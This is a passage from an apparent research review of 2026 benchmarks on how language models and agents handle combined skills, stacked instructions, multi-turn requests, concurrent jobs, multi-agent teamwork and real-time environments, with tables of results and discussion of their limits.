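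Weak single skills could produce the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B counted free slots correctly in 29% of isolated tests, so giving it those answers would help even if combining skills did not lower its accuracy. One common type of problem needs two unit conversions, two sums with durations and an answer in a fixed format. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% or 71% on each of these skills alone, and the product rule predicts 17% for the whole problem. It solved 67% of these problems without help, close to the 70% limit set by its weakest skill. This check is rough because the isolated scores are averages over many problems, but it gives no sign that combining the skills caused extra failures. STaD is better at finding the step where a model needs help than at showing that combining skills caused the failure.

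### Stacked instructions

People often combine skills without noticing, such as when they ask for a short answer in a certain format with sources. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models 1 to 20 such instructions at once. A program checked each instruction separately, and the score is the average share of instructions the model followed.

| Instructions in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
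|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

The product rule doesn't explain this decline, because that rule applies to the chance of following every instruction. If the instructions didn't affect one another, the average share of instructions followed would stay at 96% however long the list grew.

Some of the decline was unavoidable, however. Anand and Chattaraj drew the instructions at random from a pool of 22, in which 15 pairs contradict each other, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". A set of 20 instructions contains about 12 of these pairs on average, so no model could score 100%. The score also depends on which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. The instruction to output JSON, a strict data format, conflicts with nine others in the pool. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini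 produced valid JSON but broke four other instructions by doing so, and a model that ignored the JSON request would have scored higher.

To find avoidable conflicts, Anand and Chattaraj tested every pair of instructions and compared its success rate with the product of the two instructions' separate success rates. Some compatible pairs failed far more often than predicted. For example, models never managed to write exactly five bullet points and also include a section on assumptions. The researchers put the share of such pairs at about 12%, but this is just outside their 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, so the exact number is doubtful. The pattern of conflicts was moderately similar across the three models. The ranking of the models was less stable, with GPT-5-mini nearly matching Claude Sonnet 4.6 on coding tasks with 20 instructions.

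Reorganising the prompt recovered part of the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each stack as a grouped checklist, with a note on which instruction takes priority in a conflict. For stacks of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11 points and Gemini's by 3, and made no clear difference to Claude's. Claude, the stronger model, may already sort the instructions as it processes them.

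### One request spread over several turns

*SEQUOR* (2026) reports that models seem to struggle more with constraints added over the course of a conversation than with the same kind of constraints given all at once.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this effect in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete requests into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one request, Jay wants to know how long he needs to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered "3 hours" must correct its answer.

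Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when a request was split across several messages than when it was complete. This is a relative loss, so a model that scored 90% on complete requests would score about 55% on split ones. The wording of the pieces explains little of the loss, because models given all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance. Laban and colleagues counted the best answer a model gave at any point in a conversation, which, if anything, favoured the conversations by allowing several attempts.

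Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Scores on a model's better runs (the 90th percentile) fell only 16%, but the spread between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on their earlier answers. Two turns were enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when given the complete request at once and 59% when the request was split across several messages. When the user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o scored 77%. That message contained all the information in the original request, so the remaining 16-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

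Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. When a conversation goes wrong, the researchers advise users to ask the model to summarize all their requests, then start a new chat with that summary.

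In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the method to factual questions with two to four steps. They tested ten models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.6-27B. The average score, which measures how closely an answer's words match the correct ones, fell from 23.0 to 19.0 when the question came in pieces, a relative loss of 17%. This loss was smaller than in the 2025 test, but it doesn't show that models had improved, because the tasks are different and several of the models are old. When the models could also search a collection of documents, using everything the user had said so far, scores were much higher and the relative loss was 12%. The best search method lost the most points in conversation, so its lead was smaller there than in single-turn tests.

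Later requests can also lead models to break code that already worked. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 542 programming tasks with requirements that changed over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the code lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

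### Training that teaches combination

Models may fail to combine skills because they have had little practice at it. The skill-block experiment supports this, since new skills worked well with the operations they had been trained alongside. In a further test, the researchers used examples of complete two-skill tasks to adjust only the second skill's block. With 64 examples per pair, Qwen2.5-0.5B reached at least 90% on all 27 pairs, and Gemma did so on 25.

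The models retained the adjusted skill only when training also included examples of the original task. After training on eight examples of the combination alone, median accuracy on the skill by itself fell to between 1% and 23%, depending on the model and training run. When the researchers mixed in examples of the original task, accuracy stayed between 89% and 99%, though this doubled the number of examples.

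The models' training hardly carried over to new combinations. For one set of skills, training Qwen2.5-0.5B raised its accuracy to 90.4% on the pairs covered. On pairs whose first skill was left out of that training, accuracy rose from 5.7% to 10.4%. If every ordered pair needed its own examples, a library of 100 skills would require 9,900 sets of examples.

Other methods train the intermediate step itself. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes one that answered two-step questions almost as accurately as written reasoning, and more efficiently. When the training data contained all the facts needed, it beat the other methods that don't use written reasoning by more than 20%.

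Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts, could in principle teach models to combine skills more broadly, because the reward can depend on the whole task. DeepSeek used it to turn V3's base model into R1, and in Khandelwal and Pavlick's test R1 had a compositionality gap of 31%, compared with 41% for V3. But R1 could also write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the extra computation.

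The improvement did not extend to conversations. In the 2025 test by Laban and colleagues, R1 kept 61% of its performance when requests were spread over several messages, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 kept 64%. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, kept 62%. The reasoning models wrote longer answers, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

More recent work includes the conversation in training. *MAIGO* (2026) cites a method by Li and colleagues (2026) that uses reinforcement learning with a curriculum and rewards a model both for correct answers and for abstaining. The reward for abstaining discourages the model from answering too early. For example, a model that waits until it has the melting rate never has to abandon an early answer of "3 hours".

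## Experiments on agents given several jobs at once

Jobs can interfere with each other even when none depends on another's result, because they share the agent's time, computer and conversation. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect in AOS-Bench by having five systems do the same computer jobs separately and in a stream on one shared machine.

In the lighter version, ten jobs arrived over 20 minutes and the agent had 150 minutes in total. In the heavier version, twenty jobs arrived over an hour and the agent had four hours. The agent could see every job that had arrived, mark the ones it was taking on, and either do them itself or start subagents, extra agents working under its direction. At the end, test programs checked the files on the machine and scored each job from 0 to 1, regardless of whether the agent had reported success.

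| System | Ten jobs, separate | Ten jobs, stream | Loss (points) | Twenty jobs, separate | Twenty jobs, stream | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5% | 79.7% | 1.8 | 75.5% | 62.5% | 13.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 74.3% | 68.1% | 6.3 | 65.3% | 46.0% | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 85.3% | 70.9% | 14.5 | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.9% | 53.9% | 21.1 | 60.1% | 44.4% | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 54.4% | 25.1 | 58.1% | 35.4% | 22.7 |

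Every system lost between 13 and 23 points when given twenty jobs at once. With ten, the losses ranged from 1.8 points for Claude Opus 5 to 25.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the two models had nearly the same success rate on separate jobs.

Claude's loss on ten jobs may not be real, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 10.7 points to a gain of 6.1. The tests also had a fault that lowered every system's score in the lighter stream. Three jobs used the same name for their answer file, and five of the ten job sets contained two of these jobs, so at most one of the two could pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered each system's score by at least 3.9 to 6.4 points, which is more than Claude's loss.

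### More work per minute

A stream can lower the success rate and still get more done in the same time. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues divided the rate of successful work in the stream by the rate when the same system did the jobs separately, one after another:

(stream success ÷ separate success) × (separate time ÷ stream time)

In one example, a system scores 80% in 100 minutes when it gets jobs separately and 60% in 40 minutes when it gets them in a stream. Its success rate in the stream is 0.75 times as high and it works 2.5 times as fast, so it does about 1.9 times as much successful work per minute (0.75 × 2.5).

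All five systems had a ratio above 1 in both versions. With ten jobs, the ratios ranged from 1.49 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 2.22 for Kimi-K3. With twenty jobs, GLM-5.3 had the highest ratio, 2.46, because its average stream lasted 218 minutes, while the same jobs took 722 minutes when done one after another. GPT-5.6-sol gained little, with a ratio of 1.04.

Someone with a long backlog might therefore prefer the stream, but someone who needs every job done would not. The ratio can also overstate the performance of an agent that skips slow jobs, because skipping them shortens the run.

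### Where the losses come from

An agent can fail a job in the stream without making a mistake on it. It may never start the job, may still be working when time runs out, or may finish after the machine has exceeded its 8-gigabyte memory limit, in which case Zhu and colleagues gave it no credit. The table shows how often each happened with twenty jobs.

| System | Jobs never taken on | Jobs taken on but not reported done | Runs over the memory limit | Points lost in these three ways | Total loss |
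|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 19% | 3 of 15 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25% | 16% | 2 of 15 | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 30% | 14% | 0 of 15 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15% | 17% | 6 of 15 | 16.4 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 8% | 1 of 15 | 25.6 | 22.7 |

For three systems, these causes account for more than the total loss, because normally completed jobs scored higher in the stream than the same jobs did on average in separate runs, which offset part of the loss. Normally completed jobs accounted for no more than 1.3 points of loss in any system. This comparison somewhat favors the stream, since a job that reaches normal completion is more likely to have gone well, while the separate average includes runs that went badly. Under the lighter load, GPT-5.6-sol was an exception, with about half of its 14.5-point loss coming from jobs it had completed.

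The machine did not enforce the memory limit, so a scoring rule penalized overruns instead. The rule lowered Claude Opus 5's share of fully successful jobs from 68% to 60%. Half of the twelve overruns in the table happened on one set of jobs, which included a job that needed about 5 gigabytes even when it ran alone.

How much work an agent took on depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in the same version of the Claude Code harness with nearly identical settings. Claude took on all twenty jobs in every run, and its peak number of open jobs ranged from 6 to 19. DeepSeek never had more than three open at once. GLM took on all twenty in nine of its 15 runs, but in the other six it took on between five and ten and worked on one or two at a time.

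GLM kept working in those six runs, issuing 145 to 281 commands in each but checking for new jobs only 12 to 17 times. It averaged 35%, compared with 51% in the runs where it took on every job. A single run is a poor guide to how such a system will handle its next workload, because the same set of jobs could produce either pattern. In three identical repeats of one set, GLM took on 20, 8 and 8 jobs. In a separate test with thirty jobs, Kimi-K3 completed 30, 6 and 30 of them in three runs.

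GPT-5.6-sol also left jobs untouched, but lack of time alone can't explain why. Its runs with twenty jobs ended after an average of 174 minutes, more than an hour before the limit, with nearly a third of the jobs not started.

### Changing how one model works through its jobs

To test whether the number of open jobs matters, Zhu and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 under four policies.

| Policy | Success with ten jobs | Success with twenty jobs |
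|---|---|---|
| One job at a time | 39.5% | 28.6% |
| GLM-5.3 decides | 53.9% | 44.4% |
| GLM-5.3 decides, with written advice on resources and taking on work | 60.2% | 39.2% |
| Always two jobs at a time | 56.6% | 42.8% |

Agents working one job at a time left 73% of the jobs in the heavier stream unclaimed, in large part because each job took so long. When GLM ran jobs separately, an average set of twenty took 722 minutes, or about 36 minutes per job, so it could fit fewer than seven into four hours.

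A fixed rule of two jobs at a time came within 4 points of the best policy on both loads, although it didn't depend on job size or how busy the machine was. Written advice led GLM to take on more jobs in both versions, but with twenty jobs its success fell by 5 points. Starting more jobs didn't help if the agent couldn't finish them or ran out of memory. When all twenty jobs arrived at once instead of over an hour, GLM took them on sooner but exceeded the memory limit in 7 of 15 runs instead of 2. Its success fell from 44.4% to 29.9%.

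No policy raised GLM's scores to the 74.9% and 60.1% it achieved on separate jobs. Based on its running times for separate jobs, GLM would need about 180 minutes to finish ten jobs and 361 to finish twenty if it worked on two at a time, and both times exceed the limits. When the jobs were run separately, each had up to 90 minutes. Part of the gap in AOS-Bench therefore comes from a shortage of time that any worker of GLM's speed would face.

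But time explains only part of the gap. When GLM worked one job at a time and had ten hours instead of four, it closed only 26% of the distance to its self-managed score. The processors were not the bottleneck, since median use stayed below 30% of the machine's capacity under every policy while jobs were waiting.

AOS-Bench leaves out much of what makes real workloads hard to manage. Its jobs have no deadlines, priorities or links to one another, and agents must take them in order of arrival. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent starts enough work and finishes it, but not whether the agent can choose what to do first.

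### Office tasks in one long session

In *CORPGEN*, Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) took 46 office tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, and gave agents about 12, 23, 35 or all 46 of them in a single session. The agents worked through the screen, as a person would, in programs such as Excel and Word. OpenAI's computer-use-preview completed 16.7% of the tasks when it had about 12 and 8.7% when it had all 46.

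Jaye and colleagues propose four causes:

- **The context fills up.** A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If each task needs 500 tokens of notes, two open tasks need 1,000, plus whatever the agent needs to switch between them. With dozens of tasks, it has to shorten or drop some notes.
- **Tasks get mixed up.** An agent that is writing both a sales report and an engineering report may put figures from one into the other. An instruction to update "the Q4 spreadsheet" becomes ambiguous.
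- **Tasks depend on one another.** A report may need an analysis, which needs data from a colleague, who first wants to see a draft of the report.
- **Priorities need constant review.** With one task, the agent only has to choose the next step. With many, it also has to choose which task to work on, and it may spend much of its effort on that choice.

Their system, CORPGEN, addresses each of these problems. It breaks monthly goals into daily plans and then into single actions, so the agent doesn't reconsider every task at every step and can keep track of which tasks are waiting for other tasks. Subagents do research or operate programs in separate contexts and return only their results, which keeps details of different tasks apart. The system stores plans and past events outside the model's context and retrieves the few that seem relevant. When the context passes 4,000 tokens, the system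 keeps task changes and errors word for word and summarises the rest. It also skips a task after three failed attempts and saves successful runs as examples for similar tasks.

The percentages make the decline look larger than the evidence justifies, so the table converts them to numbers of finished tasks. The half tasks presumably come from averaging runs or from partial credit.

| Agent | 12 tasks | 23 tasks | 35 tasks | 46 tasks |
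|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 alone | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| UFO2 in CORPGEN | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Computer-use-preview alone | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Computer-use-preview in CORPGEN | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Computer-use-preview with layered planning | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| The same in CORPGEN | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Although the completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7%, the number of finished tasks rose from two to four. Every agent finished more tasks when given 46 than when given 12, so these results don't show that extra tasks reduced total output. The rates are also uncertain because there were so few successes. The 95% interval is roughly 5% to 45% for two successes in 12, and 3% to 20% for four in 46.

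Two other features of the experiment weaken the evidence that mixing tasks lowers performance. Every session had the same six-hour limit, so the time available per task fell from 30 minutes to less than 8. The experiment also had no condition in which agents did each task on its own, so the gap between single and combined performance can't be calculated from these results.

The evidence for the remedies is equally thin. Jaye and colleagues report that when they grouped the 46 tasks by program, CORPGEN raised completion from two tasks (4.3%) to seven (15.2%). Adding the planning and memory layer brought UFO2 from two finished tasks to four, extra planning tools added none, and saved examples of successful work added three. The largest gain thus came from the saved examples, which could help an agent just as much with one task as with 46. Results also varied between runs. UFO2 alone finished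 none of nine Word tasks in one part of the study and two of nine in another, with what appears to be the same setup.

All three agents completed a smaller share of tasks under the heaviest load than under the lightest. *AsyncTool* (2026) also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 42.6 to 32.4 when simultaneous tasks increased from two to three. But CORPGEN did not test its four causes separately, and its tasks came from a benchmark of independent tasks, so dependencies and priorities may have mattered little.

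### Is the loss in the model or in its organisation?

In AOS-Bench, most of the lost points came from jobs that the agent didn't start or finish within the limits, while Jaye and colleagues mainly blame crowded and confused contexts. To separate these two causes, an experiment has to fix the schedule and give the agent enough time, so that only the shared conversation can cause a loss.

*Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design. It used 200 programming tasks from 19 Python projects, each divided into several requests. The agent received the requests for a task either in a row or with requests for four other unfinished tasks from the same project in between. A program decided the order and told the agent which folder to work in. Each task had its own folder, so work on one could not damage another's files, and each request had a 15-minute time limit. Only the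 main task counted towards the score.

All seven systems did worse with interruptions, by 6.0 to 15.0 points and by 11.5 on average. Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5% to 41.5%, while GLM-5.3 fell from 49.0% to 43.0% and moved ahead of Claude. In some runs the agents confused the tasks' requirements or lost track of earlier ones. In one project, an agent planned to gather changes from several folders when it should have submitted only those for the main task.

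Chang and colleagues then changed what the model read in two ways. They added a router, which used a model to decide which task each request belonged to and hid most of the conversation about unrelated tasks. They also added a short record of each task's goal, progress and remaining work. The table shows the results for the two models they tested, both in the OpenCode harness.

| Model | Setup | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Gap (points) |
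|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Ordinary conversation | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | With router | 45.5% | 42.5% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | With router and task records | 46.0% | 47.0% | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Ordinary conversation | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | With router | 49.5% | 46.5% | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | With router and task records | 49.5% | 48.5% | 1.0 |

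The gap almost disappeared, while performance without interruptions hardly changed. By default the same model did the coding, sorted the requests and wrote the records, so the models already had the ability they needed. This is good evidence that the loss came from how the harness organised the conversation. But the sample was small, with two models in one harness, and each system did each task only once per condition.

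The result fits the idea that crowded contexts cause losses, but it is less clear how much of the loss comes from mixing up similar tasks. The average gap was 8.1 points when the other tasks involved files in the same folder and 14.9 points when they involved files elsewhere. If mix-ups were the main cause, the same-folder gap should have been larger. The two groups contained different main tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

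AOS-Bench's results are more mixed. Three models in the same harness managed the same jobs very differently, so the model clearly matters when it decides what to start. But making GLM-5.3 work on two jobs at a time instead of one raised its success by 14 to 17 points. A harness can make some of these decisions for the model, though no policy in the study removed the loss.

There is also little sign that some models are good at handling several jobs in general. GLM-5.3 lost 21 points on ten jobs in AOS-Bench but only 6 in Switch-SWE, while Claude Opus 5 lost 2 points in AOS-Bench and 12 in Switch-SWE. Switch-SWE set the order of work, so GLM-5.3's tendency to ignore new jobs could not lower its score there. The harness and settings also differed for GLM-5.3, and Claude Opus 5 used a lower reasoning setting in Switch-SWE, so these results don't show how much the kind of task mattered.

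### Splitting linked work among several agents

Giving each job to a different agent would keep the conversations separate, but agents with linked jobs must exchange results and keep their work consistent.

*MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with four systems that divide the work among several agents, using 48 business and software tasks. Each task had 3 to 10 substantial parts, some of which depended on the results of others. The single agent and the four systems all used the same model, either GPT-6 Luna or DeepSeek-Flash with its written reasoning switched off. They also had the same limit on total tokens for each task, so the teams could not win by being allowed more computation.

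| System | Progress, GPT-6 Luna | Tasks fully solved | Progress, DeepSeek-Flash | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17.7% | 2 of 48 | 21.9% | 3 of 48 |
| Meta-Team | 22.6% | 3 of 48 | 23.9% | 2 of 48 |
| Superagent | 9.7% | 1 of 48 | 7.7% | 0 of 48 |
| Magentic-One | 6.5% | 0 of 48 | 7.6% | 0 of 48 |
| AOrchestra | 5.4% | 0 of 48 | 6.0% | 0 of 48 |

Progress is the average share of a task's goals that a system achieved. Only Meta-Team made more progress than the single agent, by 5 points with one model and 2 with the other. It had adjusted its teams on practice tasks before the test, which may account for some of its lead. Meta-Team fully solved one more task than the single agent with GPT-6 Luna and one fewer with DeepSeek-Flash. No system fully solved more than 3 of the 48 tasks, although reference solutions passed all of them.

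The failures show that agents working on separate parts of a job need to keep those parts consistent. In one task, some Meta-Team agents booked training sessions for 20 volunteers and others entered the sessions in calendars. The booked dates and calendar dates differed for 11 volunteers, and still differed for 6 after a correction. In another task, AOrchestra's agents produced a set of allocations and a set of inspections that each made sense alone, but 39 of the 48 inspections didn't match the allocations. In a software task, one agent wrote code that called a component another agent had never built.

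Missing work was a bigger problem than contradictory work. Chen and colleagues checked 14 links between parts in nine business tasks that the systems attempted with DeepSeek-Flash. For Meta-Team, 36% of the links were correct, 9% were inconsistent, and 56% could not work because the result on at least one side was missing. The sample is small and the percentages are averages over tasks, but they suggest that better communication alone would not have fixed most of the failed links.

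Agents can also do worse when results arrive while they are working. In *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a main agent delegated work to subagents on 200 tasks. It received their results either all together, after every subagent had stopped, or one at a time while it was working. Average success was 29.7% when the results came together and 26.0% when they came one at a time, and all nine models showed a drop. In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer before a subagent had delivered a plan that the answer needed. This ended the run and cancelled the subagent, so the plan never arrived.

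A late result may also be out of date. In one task, the agent has already saved an agreement to buy goods for $42 when an older offer arrives, and it must leave the agreement unchanged. Telling three of the models to rebuild their plan after every result raised their scores on such events by only about 3 points out of 100. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) found a related problem in voice agents, all five of which took longer to start tools and announce results when a task needed several tools.

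Splitting work among agents can help a great deal when the parts are largely independent. In Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried's *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager divided a computer task among up to four subagents and revised the plan as they reported back. Each subagent had its own virtual machine, so one could compare hotels for a trip from London to Seoul while another looked for flights. On Odysseys, a set of long web tasks, success rose from 8.5% with a single agent to 34.0%, and the median time fell from 162 minutes to 110. On three other benchmarks, gains ranged from 3.4 to 8.7 points.

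The manager in those runs was Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the Qwen3.6-27B that did the work, so some of the gain could have come from the stronger model. When Koh and colleagues made Qwen its own manager, success on Odysseys still reached 32.0%, so nearly all of the improvement there came from the new organisation. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen gained only 0.2 to 3.0 points by managing itself.

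Success also depended on whether the manager could change its plan. On 36 desktop tasks with a smaller model doing the work, the success rate was 28% when the manager had to keep its first plan and 58% when it could change it up to ten times. This may help explain why results differ so much between team designs. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared seven single-agent and multi-agent designs on ten benchmarks, all with the older GPT-4.1, and likewise found gains on some tasks and losses on others.

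Newer models still have these problems. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests conflicts between agents that use computers, GPT-6 Astra passed 28.7% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed 25.2% (each plus or minus almost 2 points). On the hardest tasks, they passed 18.6% and 13.6%. These scores suggest a modest improvement at most, but they don't show whether the loss from working together has shrunk, because there are no matching scores for agents working alone.

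## Tests in which the world keeps moving while the model thinks

Most AI benchmarks don't penalize slow thinking, because the test environment changes only after the model acts. *ARE* (2025) points out that in Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending business, time advances only when the agent acts, and customer purchases arrive in one batch each simulated morning. Some simulated household robots also stand still while a language model plans, but a driverless car has to plan while traffic keeps moving.

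### What goes wrong when a decision takes time

A moving environment changes at set intervals whether or not the model has finished reasoning. The difficulty depends on how much reasoning the model can do between changes. If the intervals are long enough, the environment is effectively no different from one that pauses while the model reasons.

Suppose a model is playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road. A car may hit the frog while the model is working out whether a free lane is safe. If the model cuts its reasoning short, it may move the frog in front of a car it could have avoided. Most agents also receive new observations only after they act, so the model may be reasoning about traffic that has already moved.

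*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* measured these errors by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, in several ways. The table shows how often three versions won a Frogger task that none had practised, which was to cross the road and return to the starting cell. The researchers measured time in tokens, so "50" means the cars moved after every 50 tokens the model wrote.

| How the model trained | 400 tokens | 200 | 100 | 50 |
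|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waited | 49% | 8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| With a fixed limit on reasoning before each move | 97% | 28% | 27% | 24% |
| In a running game, with gradually rising speed | 95% | 92% | 88% | 69% |

The model trained in a game that waited for its moves never made a bad move at any speed, and lost only when cars hit the frog while it was reasoning. The model with a fixed limit always moved in time, but at the fastest speed it lost 76% of games through bad moves. The third model made both kinds of error, but far fewer in total.

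That third model practised in a running game that gradually sped up from 1,600 tokens per change, and it saw new observations while reasoning. In Snake, the study's other game, practice in a running game raised the score at the fastest speed from 0.02 to 0.55 out of 1. Adding observations during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and speeding the game up gradually during training raised it to 0.85.

Reasoning was still worth the time it took under pressure. On the games used in training, the third model outperformed a version that acted immediately, without reasoning, by an average of 33%. However, this result comes from simple games and one small model. Nobody could train a robot in the same gradual way, because the physical world can't be slowed down.

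### Games and phones that don't wait

Older game tests suggested that timing was a small part of the problem. In *VideoGameBench* (Zhang and Griffiths, 2025), models had to finish popular 1990s games using only the screen image and a description of the goals and controls. The best score was 0.48% when the games ran continuously and 1.6% in a version that paused while the model was thinking. Pausing roughly tripled the score, but the models still failed at almost everything.

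By 2026, models were good enough at some tasks for timing to matter much more. Tang and colleagues compared tasks that kept running with tasks that paused while the model thought. Claude Opus 5 fell 86 points short of a perfect score in real time and 30 points short with pauses. These tasks differ from those in VideoGameBench, so the scores don't measure progress between the two years.

In other tests, events arrive while the agent is busy. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) has 1,120 scenarios set on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps. In one, the agent asks several colleagues who will order a cab, and must order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes. In another, the agent must change the calendar if a friend suggests a different time for a meeting. The phone's clock runs while the model writes, and the agent sees waiting notifications only before each new step.

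GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the best overall score among the 2025 models tested, at 42%, but it failed on time-sensitive tasks. The overall score covers search, ambiguous requests and other difficulties as well as timing. Froger and colleagues also let agents make several tool calls at once. This saved time and tokens but didn't raise the success rate, so waiting for calls to run one at a time was not what held the models back.

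### A fast model paired with a slower one

The usual remedy is to run two controllers at once, a fast one that reacts to events and a slower one that plans in the background. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a system, AgileThinker, for the games Freeway, Snake and Overcooked. It consistently beat agents that only reacted or only planned as the tasks got harder and the time got shorter.

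Pairing two controllers may still work less well than training one model for a world that keeps moving. On tasks the models hadn't trained on in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, AgileThinker earned an average of 18% of the possible reward, compared with 83% for the model with all three parts of the training. But the researchers built their version of AgileThinker from the model trained on games that pause while it thinks, so the result doesn't show how well a pair would do if both controllers had trained in real time.

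Voice assistants now divide work in the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a new family of voice models for ChatGPT on 8 July. One of them, GPT-Live-1, is "full-duplex", meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), it can pass difficult reasoning and actions to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra and keep talking while it waits. The benefit for hard questions is large. *One model talks another one thinks* reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 45.3% for ChatGPT's previous voice mode.

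The two models can get out of sync, however, because the user may change a request while the slower model is working on it. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has asked for both a browser game and a plan for snacks, and then says "make it sixty dollars". The fast model receives the words but has no information about which version of each task is current, while the slow model has the details of its own task but doesn't follow the conversation. The assistant may therefore apply the new budget to the game instead of the snacks. It may also present a draft that the user has already rejected, or record an answer as delivered although the user interrupted it halfway.

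Jarvis adds a third component that has access to the conversation and a numbered list of task versions. A program writes the options, a model chooses among them, and the program rejects any choice that refers to an outdated version. Wang and colleagues tested these checks in 240 scripted conversations with corrections, cancellations and interruptions at awkward moments. The full system handled all 240 correctly. Without the check on finished results, users heard an outdated answer in 72 runs. Without the check on plans, the system also carried out an outdated action in those 72 runs. Without a record of what had been played, it marked as delivered 36 answers that the user had not fully heard.

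On 278 customer-service tasks, Jarvis solved 192, while Qwen Audio Agent, another coordination system, solved 29 with the same voice and background models. This difference probably doesn't show how much outdated requests harm performance, because callers in that test rarely change a request while the system is working on it. Qwen Audio Agent also solved none of the tasks that required changing a database, and in a separate test it gave no audible answer to 32 of 100 recordings. With two other voice models, Jarvis solved only 38 and 33 tasks. The scripted conversations are better evidence that separate fast and slow models need something to keep them synchronized.

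### The same customer-service tasks in text and speech

Those 278 tasks come from *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to compare text with live speech. It takes tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company from a text benchmark and has a simulated customer make the requests by phone. In one call, the customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. A program checks the final state of the database, whether the agent used text or speech.

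In the clean condition, callers have American accents and never interrupt. The realistic condition adds other accents, background noise, gaps in the audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks meant for someone else, such as "hold on".

| Model | Text | Clean speech | Realistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's voice model | – | 51% | 38% |
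| OpenAI's voice model | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google's voice model | – | 31% | 26% |

The text and voice scores come from different models, so speech alone may not explain the drop from 85% to 51%. GPT-4.1, which answered without reasoning first, scored only 3 points more in text than the best voice model did in clean speech. Much of the gap to GPT-5 may therefore come from a lack of reasoning. *Talk2Agent* (2026) used the same agent throughout and changed only how it received requests. A Gemini-based agent scored 61.8 with typed requests and between 58.5 and 59.3 with spoken ones, so speech lowers scores only slightly when there is no live conversation.

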